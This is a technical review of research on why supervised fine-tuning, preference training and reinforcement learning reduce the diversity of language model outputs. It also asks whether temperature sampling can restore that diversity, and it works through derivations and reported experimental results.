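Fine-tuning stops well short of the minimum of the cross-entropy loss, where the model would reproduce every pattern in the examples at its true frequency, including the rare ones. Klypa and Cherednichenko's *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* attributes the loss of diversity to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting answers it learned in pretraining.

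Underestimating a rare pattern adds little to the average training loss. Suppose 1% of the example answers follow a rare pattern and the model gives it a probability of 0.1%. This tenfold error adds only about 0.014 to the average loss. If the model instead gives 25% to a pattern that makes up half the examples, the twofold error adds about 0.144, ten times as much. Getting the common patterns right therefore reduces the loss much more. A stock opening that thousands of examples share also gets thousands of updates, while an unusual one may get only a handful.

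Forgetting affects answers that don't appear in the fine-tuning examples. Because they are absent, training only pushes their probability down, even if they were good answers that the base model gave often.

To measure the overall loss of variety, Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers. They scored the overlap in wording between different answers to the same prompt on a scale from 0 to 100. On a set of short instructions, the overlap rose in all six models. In Mistral-12B, for example, it rose from 12.7 to 44.5, while the model's quality score rose from 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5. On story continuations, the overlap rose in every model except Qwen-3-8B, which had already been through post-training and started with much more overlap than the others.

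The evidence for the two causes is less direct. The researchers replaced cross-entropy with other losses and checked whether diversity improved. Focal loss, which gives more weight to tokens the model predicts poorly, reduced Mistral's overlap from 44.5 to 29.3. GEM, a loss intended to limit forgetting, reduced it to 27.7. The researchers' own loss, TOFU, combines the two and did better than either.

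Even if both losses work, that does not confirm the explanation behind them, because both also discourage very confident predictions. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM's updates are the same as those of cross-entropy applied to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. Training with GEM could therefore produce a flatter distribution whether or not the model remembers more of its pretraining. Separating the causes would require checking whether the answers that came back are rare patterns from Alpaca or answers that the base model used to give.

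### When fine-tuning restores variety

If SFT reproduces the diversity of its training examples, it should also be able to diversify the answers of a model that is too narrow. Skobelev and colleagues tested this with their collision ratio, $R = C(q)/C(p)$, which is above 1 when the model's answers match each other more often than the target population's answers do.

They first ask which way the error should go when the training data are limited. Imagine fitting many models, each to a fresh sample from the same population. Let $b$ be the difference between the models' average probabilities and the true ones, $p$. The expected ratio is then

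$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\underbrace{\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(q)}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\lVert b\rVert^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{2\,p^\top b}_{\text{alignment}}\Big]$$

The variance term measures how much the fitted models differ from one another, and it can only raise the ratio. Suppose a population gives three answers equally often, and a model copies the frequencies in a sample of six. If the sample contains four of one answer and one each of the others, two answers drawn from the model match half the time, compared with a third of the time in the population. Other samples would favour other answers, so there is no bias on average, but each model is still likely to be too concentrated. For such models, the expected ratio is exactly $1 + (N-1)/n$, where $N$ is the population's effective number of answers and $n$ is the number of examples. In this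 example, $N = 3$ and $n = 6$, so the expected ratio is 1.33.

Squared bias also raises the ratio $R$, but the alignment term can raise or lower it. Suppose variance is negligible and a population gives three answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that gives them with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 overweights the most common answer, so alignment is positive and $R$ is 1.51. If the model instead uses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it underweights that answer, and $R$ is 0.70 because alignment is negative and outweighs the squared bias. Limited data can therefore leave a model either too narrow or too varied.

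The researchers then prove that the error must vanish as the fit improves:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The proof compares pairs of answers from the population with pairs from the model. The two match rates can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions of pairs. This divergence is twice the divergence between the distributions of single answers. The bound also holds when $C$ measures average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of exact matches.

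The right-hand side contains the same KL divergence that SFT reduces. If two people give the same answer 30% of the time and the divergence is 0.01, two answers sampled from the model must match between 20% and 40% of the time. The bound is much less useful for long texts, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 200-token answer has a divergence of 2, and the bound allows any match rate.

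Small errors can also multiply over a long answer. Skobelev and colleagues illustrate this with a text of 50 choices, each with 100 equally likely continuations and 1,000 training examples. If a model copies the frequencies in those examples, the chance of two outputs matching is expected to be only 1.099 times too high at each choice, but about 112 times too high for the complete text. The researchers don't offer this as a forecast, because real language models share what they learn between contexts.

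### Tests on artificial languages, surveys and programs

To measure the three terms separately, the researchers built two artificial languages whose probabilities they knew exactly. Each token in these languages depends on the previous 16. They trained 10,000 small models on each language, 100 at each of 100 sample sizes. For the first language, the models started from random weights. The alignment term was negative at every sample size, and with the least data it made the models too varied. At most of the larger sizes, the other two terms outweighed it and the models were too narrow.

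In the second language, the models strongly favoured 32 common tokens at the start. With only 500 training sequences, the expected ratio was about 4.5, almost entirely because of variance. Alignment added to the concentration only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, and explained at most 31% of it. The languages and model sizes also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting point.

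The second experiment used human answers to two US opinion surveys, the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies, and to the World Values Survey. The researchers fine-tuned four small assistant models to answer as a person of a given age, sex, education and place would. They then compared each model's answer probabilities with those of real respondents in the same group. The table gives the median ratio on the GSS.

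| Model | Before fine-tuning | Highest during the experiment | With all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

The third column covers fine-tuning runs on sets from 8 examples up to 4.7 million. Qwen3.5-2B started with the right amount of variety and lost more than half of it in one of the small runs, so a little fine-tuning can cause collapse even when the human data is varied. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

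A matching ratio shows only that the amount of variety is right, but in the surveys the distribution of answers also moved closer to people's. The median total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to other answers to match people's, fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The ratios also stayed close to 1 when the researchers compared the models with respondents who were not in the training data. But those respondents answered the same questions used in training, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would match people's variety on new questions.

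The third experiment gave weaker support. The researchers fine-tuned the same four models on human contestants' solutions to programming problems from Project CodeNet, and compared programs by the structure of their code. Gemma-3-4b-it, which had been too repetitive, went from 1.64 to 0.97, and Qwen3.5-2B, which had been too varied, went from 0.74 to 0.92. Gemma-2-2b-it only moved from 1.04 to 0.97, about as far below the target of 1 as it had been above it. Qwen3.5-4B went from 0.84 to 1.00, but its score before fine-tuning covers only the 13.5% of its programs that were valid Python.

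### Why more instruction data has the opposite effect

Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on more instruction examples made models' stories less varied. Across training runs, the models that best predicted held-out examples also wrote the least varied stories. This is consistent with the survey results, because in both cases the model moves towards the spread of its training data. The survey data contain many people's different answers to the same question, while instruction data contain a much narrower choice of plans than pretraining text does.

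The two studies also use different baselines. Skobelev and colleagues compare the model with its training data, while Springer and colleagues compare it with the base model. Suppose a base model has ten effective choices and the instruction data have three. Fine-tuning that takes the model from ten to three moves Skobelev and colleagues' ratio from 0.3 to 1, which counts as perfect calibration to the data. By Springer and colleagues' comparison, the same training has removed 70% of the variety. If an assistant instead has two effective choices and the people it should imitate have five, training on enough of their answers raises it to five, which is an improvement on both measures.

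The claim in Skobelev and colleagues' title, that fine-tuning fixes mode collapse, therefore depends on having many varied answers to the kind of question users will ask. Surveys supply these easily because each answer is a single letter. Stories and advice have far more possible answers, and a dataset with one model-written reply per prompt is a poor sample of them.

### Where the lighthouse keepers come from

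If fine-tuned models only copied their examples, the stories they write most often would be common in their training data. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) checked this for one recurring kind of story. Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model) using five bare requests such as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51%, "keeper" in 48% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%.

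Olmo 3's training data are public, so the researchers could search them for the same words. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |

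The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels, which suggests that the models picked them up there. But they are still far rarer than in the models' own stories, and "keeper" is actually less common in the post-training stories than in pretraining fiction. Of the 78,958 stories that the researchers identified in the post-training data, 3,053 contained any of the 11 words, or just under 4%. (Their counts for the separate training stages add up to 3,010.)

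Hamilton and Mimno found the 3,053 stories by matching words, including ordinary ones such as "baker" and "mayor", so many of the stories may have nothing to do with Elias or lighthouses. They did not retrain the model without these stories to see whether the pattern disappeared. They conclude that the frequency of these words in the training data does not explain their dominance. They suggest, without testing it, that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) overstates this result by describing it as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents.

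Copying may be a simpler explanation. The 4% is an average over all kinds of story requests, and many of the stories are fan fiction, whose characters already have names. SFT fits answers to their prompts, so the relevant figure is the share of these words in answers to requests as bare as "Write a story," which the study does not report. If that share were close to 88%, copying would be enough to explain the pattern.

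Mozo Quesada and colleagues show how widespread the repetition is, though they did not trace it themselves. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each around a sequence of five pictures or words. On average, a model gave its most-used name to more than a fifth of its named characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. Real-world popularity doesn't account for this. Even Leo, which also tops the French birth register, went to 16.6% of the characters in the French stories but only 0.7% of French babies.

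The researchers also told each model not to use the 20 names it used most. Other names then became common, such as "Hemlock" in stories by Google's Gemma, but overall repetition still fell by more than three quarters. The training data may therefore explain why a model repeated Elara in particular, but models still repeat certain names, to a lesser degree, when their most common ones are banned.

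Hamilton and Mimno's counts also suggest that later training stages may contribute. The 11 words appear in 3.0% of the stories in Olmo 3's SFT data, 8.0% of those in its preference data and 10.9% of those in its reinforcement learning data. Sending the same five requests to the released model from each stage would show when lighthouses start to appear in its stories.

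## Why do preference training and reinforcement learning narrow them further?

Supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards a set of example answers, while preference training and reinforcement learning raise the probability of answers that score well. The usual objective turns small differences in score into very large differences in probability, and training can favour one answer even when several score equally well.

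### The optimum under a KL penalty

RLHF usually maximizes the expected reward minus a KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is usually the model as it stood after SFT. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the model's own answers, so both terms fit into one average:

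$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, gives a proper distribution, $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Training cannot change $Z$, so the best possible model is the one that brings the divergence to zero:

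$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built DPO on this result. They describe the penalty as a safeguard that maintains diversity and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that at common settings it does no such thing. Their main tool is the ratio between two answers, $a$ and $b$, in which $Z$ cancels:

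$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the better answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.01$, it becomes 22,000 times as likely. With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, it becomes about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ times as likely, so the model will practically never produce the other answer, even though it scored almost as well.

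If the rewards are tied, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio stays the same as in the reference model for any $\beta$. The optimum therefore preserves any imbalance between tied answers, including narrowing from SFT. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse. If the reference model splits 99% to 1% between two answers and raters are evenly divided, the optimum is still 99% to 1%.

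Some researchers have hoped to avoid the problem by reversing the penalty to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, because this direction has a reputation for spreading probability widely. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Tied answers again keep their old ratio, and a weak penalty again produces a single peak. The peak is much less extreme, though. In the example with rewards 0.1 apart and $\beta = 0.001$, the better answer gets 99.5% and the other 0.5%. Someone who draws a thousand samples would see the second answer about five times under this penalty and never under the usual one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also think the choice matters, and argue that the field's focus on the usual direction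 has led it to overlook other divergences that could protect success over repeated attempts.

These formulas describe the optimum of training, but real training may stop well short of it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot requests with a reward model and GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The trained model's distribution was still far from a single peak. Mean embedding distance fell from 0.220 to 0.193, and the number of functionally distinct answers barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96.

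### A shared taste for familiar text

Exact ties may be rare in preference data, because raters can have a consistent liking for one kind of answer that has nothing to do with its merit. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favour text that is familiar and easy to process, and call this typicality bias. They use a base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a text is, and write the reward as

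$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real merit, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. The researchers tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and checked whether the more typical answer scored higher on helpfulness. It tended to, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the log-probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did.

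Putting this reward into the KL-penalized optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, the optimum raises the reference probabilities to the power $\gamma$ and rescales them. Suppose four equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 5. The fifth powers are 0.01024, 0.00243, 0.00032 and 0.00001, which add up to 0.013. Dividing by that total gives about 0.79, 0.19, 0.02 and 0.001, so the most likely joke becomes nearly twice as likely and the least likely joke almost disappears.

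This is the sharpened form of collapse, so applying a temperature of 5 to the probabilities of whole jokes would restore the base model's proportions. The researchers similarly conclude that the variety survives in the model, and they propose a new style of prompt to bring it out.

The size of the effect is doubtful for answers longer than a word or two. The estimate of $\alpha$ is based on log-probability per token, but the formula for $\gamma$ needs the log-probability of the whole answer. For a single-token answer the two are the same, and with $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6.7. For a 20-token answer, the same preference adds only a twentieth as much per unit of total log-probability, so $\gamma$ is about 1.3. The probability of the favourite joke would then rise from 40% to 44%. Matching answers for correctness also leaves other differences between them. A typical answer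 may be clearer as well as more familiar, so part of $\alpha$ may measure real merit.

### How a majority taste takes over

People also disagree with one another, and a single reward hides this. Reward models usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring $a$ to $b$ is $p = e^{r(a)}/(e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)})$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. It follows that $e^{r(a)-r(b)}$ equals the odds, $p/(1-p)$. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, insert this into the optimum and find that

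$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Developers reportedly set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1 typically, so training raises the odds that people prefer one answer to another to a power between 10 and 100. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer $a$ to the alternative, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the reference model gives both answers equally often. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, and the trained model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Even a 55/45 split in preferences becomes an 88/12 split in the model's answers. With the same reference model, the answers would match the population's preferences only at $\beta = 1$.

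The same mechanism applies to weak preferences. If raters slightly favour one of two synonyms, the optimal policy uses that word nearly every time.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty because one number controls both how peaked the result is and how closely the model keeps to the reference model's habits. This is consistent with Rafailov and colleagues' statement, based on the same formula, that a stronger penalty makes the result less peaked. A stronger penalty also ties the model more closely to the reference model, so developers who want the model to improve keep the penalty weak and get a peaked result.

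Exaggerating the majority view somewhat may be useful. Raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, the dataset Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement is probably error. When one answer really is better and some raters misjudged it, amplifying the majority corrects the mistake. But the formula suppresses minority tastes in the same way it suppresses mistakes.

### What DPO does to rejected answers

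DPO aims at the same optimum. For a pair in which raters chose answer $y_w$ over answer $y_l$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Writing $\hat r(y)$ for $\beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, each training step moves the weights in the direction

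$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l)\big]$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the chosen answer scores further above the rejected one.

The DPO loss depends only on how likely the chosen answer is relative to the rejected one, so it can improve while both become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can minimize the loss by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. The rejected answer also tends to get the stronger push, because the loss uses logarithms and its slope with respect to a probability is steeper when that probability is small. In an example from *AdaDPO* (2026),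 the chosen answer has probability 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, so the slope is five times as steep for the rejected answer.

When training lowers the probability of a rejected answer, the lost probability goes mostly to whatever the model already favored. Once the chosen and rejected answers have diverged, the rejected answer's later tokens follow words that the chosen one doesn't contain, so training lowers their probability without directly raising that of any alternative. Suppose the model gives four possible tokens 70%, 20%, 9% and 1% at such a point, and the rejected answer used the last. A gradient step of size one on the logits, taken to lower that token's log-probability, reduces its logit by 0.99 and raises the others by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.09, in proportion to their probabilities. The probabilities become 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The leading token gains ten percentage points, nearly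 all of them from two tokens that no rater had rejected. Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect, and *MaPPO* (2025) summarizes it as draining probability from every response except the most confident one.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measured the effect in Pythia-410M, a small open model, trained on HH-RLHF. The log-likelihood of rejected answers fell by 26.35, as intended, but the log-likelihood of chosen answers also fell, by 11.90, making them about 150,000 times less likely. The log-likelihood of the model's own top choices rose by 5.85. Changes this large could make good answers too unlikely to sample, whereas the optimum that DPO is meant to approximate would have kept the chosen answers likely enough to sample.

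Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers removes part of the problem. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which used such a term, the implied reward of rejected answers fell to −14.2, but that of chosen answers stayed within 0.08 of zero. Squeezing also isn't universal. Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO slightly increased diversity on three mathematics and programming tasks in Olmo 3's Think line.

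### Rewarding every correct answer equally

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. Because all correct answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy under a KL penalty would keep them in the same proportions to each other as in the reference model. Actual training can change those proportions, because it can reinforce an answer only if that answer appears in a sample.

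Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the effect for a model that chooses directly among a few outcomes. If training follows the slope of the expected reward, the log-ratio of two outcomes $i$ and $j$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where the advantage, $a_i$, is the outcome's reward minus the current average. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 20%, and a wrong answer 40%. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. Their signals are 0.16 and 0.08, and the more common answer pulls ahead although the rewards are equal. Following the equation until wrong answers have dropped to 1% takes the ratio between the correct ones from 2 to about 8.

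As accuracy rises, the advantage of a correct answer shrinks towards zero, so the drift slows but never quite stops. Sinha and colleagues also used GRPO to train a policy on a grid with four equally rewarded regions. Even with a bonus for randomness, the policy put most of its probability on one region.

They also state that collapse is inevitable with or without a KL penalty. That conflicts with the optimum derived above. A KL penalty pulls tied answers back towards their reference ratio, and training that ran to completion would end at that ratio. With a weak penalty, the pull may be too small to matter before training stops.

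An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues supports this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one run settled on a single answer. In most of these runs the answer was 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum cannot explain this collapse, since it would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. In the runs that settled on 2, the less likely answer overtook the more likely one, which Sinha and colleagues' equation does not allow either. This probably happened because 2 was sampled more often by chance early in training, and reinforcement then increased its lead.

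### Do base models solve more problems in many attempts?

In mathematics and programming, narrowing shows up in pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, its pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time, and RLVR changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Across the two problems, average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

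Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. The result held for models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

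Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had a sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. The sampling settings could also have biased the comparison, since a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 exclude more possible outputs when a model's distribution is already concentrated. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped only slightly, so the settings are probably not the main reason for the gap between the models.

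Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample but adds no new reasoning. The first claim has better support than the second. Part of the evidence for the second is that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) argues that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. Training typically samples eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate at least one of 256 attempts will almost always succeed. Further training on the problem can barely improve its pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of problems. The last 15 passes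 raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others. Some of the gains and losses are due to chance, because a model with a 0.5% success rate fails 256 times in a row about 28% of the time. More convincingly, when Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. So the decline seems to come from how RLVR distributes its updates across problems, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

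The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model learned beforehand. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When applied after SFT on solutions to the same questions, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites another dissent from the developers of ProRL, who argue that much longer training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model does not solve even with extensive sampling.

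Later work has not overturned Yue and colleagues' basic observation. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how well the base model does on them. It treats those the base model solves only after repeated attempts as the ones where training can do the most damage, since the model has little ability to lose on problems it never solves. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) suggests that much of the narrowing isn't needed for the gain in accuracy. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10% to 19%, and cut the number of different openings in 16 answers from 15.6 to 3.2. But the two models' most likely token differed at only about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's choice at those positions and sampling from the base model everywhere else kept 90.5% of the accuracy gain, and produced more varied answers and a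 higher pass@256 than the trained model did.

### Where the explanations disagree

The accounts make different predictions about two equally good answers, one of which starts out twice as likely as the other.

| Explanation | Final odds | Effect of a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| KL-penalized optimum, tied rewards | 2 to 1 | none |
| Typicality bias with $\gamma = 5$ | 32 to 1 | odds move back towards 2 to 1 |
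| More updates for likelier answers | grow throughout training (8 to 1 in the example) | odds move back towards 2 to 1 |
| DPO's push on rejected answers | depend on which pairs are in the data | the push fades sooner |

Olmo 3 seems to contradict several explanations for this narrowing. Its developers ran reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, yet the RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the optimal policy without a penalty puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, but that theorem assumes there is only one such answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), all correct answers share the highest reward, so any division of probability among them is optimal, and the one the model ends up with depends on the path training takes.

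On that path, the amount of training probably matters more than the KL penalty. The RL-Zero models had not moved far from the base model, and most of the 15 tasks were outside what each had been rewarded for. The loss was larger where the reward applied and the model still had diversity to lose. On GSM8K, the reinforcement learning stage of the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's diversity, also without a KL penalty.

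Adding a KL penalty does not reliably help. Yue and colleagues compared training without the penalty to training with a coefficient of 0.001. Pass@1 was similar, but pass@128 was much lower with the penalty, even though a pull towards the base model should raise it.

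## Can temperature or token cut-offs bring the lost answers back?

If training had only raised the probability of every whole answer to a power $\gamma$, sampling whole answers at temperature $\gamma$ would restore the original proportions, as in the typicality-bias example. In practice, software applies temperature to one token at a time, and training usually does more than sharpen the distribution.

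### Heating tokens is not the same as heating answers

Token temperature rescales the probabilities at every step, dividing them by a total, $Z_t$. Over a whole answer $x$, this gives

$$r(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\prod_t Z_t(x_{<t})}, \qquad Z_t(x_{<t}) = \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t})^{1/T}$$

Whole-answer temperature has the same numerator but divides every answer by the same constant. As *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, the two methods agree only if the product of the $Z_t$ is the same for every answer. It rarely is, because $Z_t$ depends on the words already written. At temperatures above 1, $Z_t$ is larger where the model is less sure of the next token, so token temperature gives too little probability to answers that pass through those points.

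*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) illustrates the difference with a language of two tokens, a and b, and answers two tokens long. Using the same numbers, the table shows whether a token temperature of 2 restores the original distribution after sharpening with $\gamma = 2$.

| | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Whole answers sharpened | 77.7% | 1.0% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
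| After token temperature 2 | 59.2% | 6.6% | 17.1% | 17.1% |

The second token's odds return exactly to their original values, but 66% of the answers now start with *a*, compared with 60% originally. Sharpening had raised the probability of *a* partly because it usually leads to one very likely answer, and a sampler chooses the first token without information about what follows. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that an exact match requires information about all possible continuations of each candidate token, which is why approximations that need little compute are hard to find.

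Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) and later work sample from distributions over whole answers, but to sharpen a base model. *Power-SMC* (2026), for example, draws tokens from a simpler distribution and corrects the result with a weight at each step. These methods might also flatten a collapsed model, but none of these papers tests that.

Token temperature repairs most of the collapse in the two-token example, but it can also make collapse worse. Skobelev and colleagues prove that raising whole-answer temperature never reduces the effective number of answers, but give a case where raising token temperature does. Suppose a model stops immediately with probability 0.4 and otherwise continues with one of 100 equally likely endings. Two samples match with probability $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.16$, equivalent to about six equally likely answers. A very high token temperature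 makes stopping and continuing equally likely, but it can't spread the 100 endings more evenly because they are already equally likely. The chance of a match rises to 0.25, and the effective number of answers falls to four.

### What no temperature can change

Skobelev and colleagues also derive what temperature leaves alone, even when it acts on whole answers. For any two answers $a$ and $b$,

$$\log \frac{q_T(a)}{q_T(b)} = \frac{1}{T} \log \frac{q(a)}{q(b)}$$

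Raising the temperature shrinks every log-ratio between token probabilities by the same factor without changing its sign, so it cannot undo a reordering of the tokens. Adjusting the temperature can recover the target distribution only if that distribution is proportional to a power of the model's distribution.

In their example, the model gives six outcomes probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12%, 7%, 4% and 2%. The target is 30%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 25% and 30%, which amounts to four effective choices. A temperature of about 1.5 also gives the model four effective choices, but the last outcome gets only 4.5% instead of 30%. Matching the target would still require moving 43% of the probability to other outcomes, compared with 49% before the temperature change.

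The OLMo experiment mentioned earlier, in which a temperature of about 1.9 matched the entropy of the training data, had a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* reports that fewer of the continuations sampled at that temperature fell in the region that real continuations occupy, and that a separate language model assigned them lower probability than real text.

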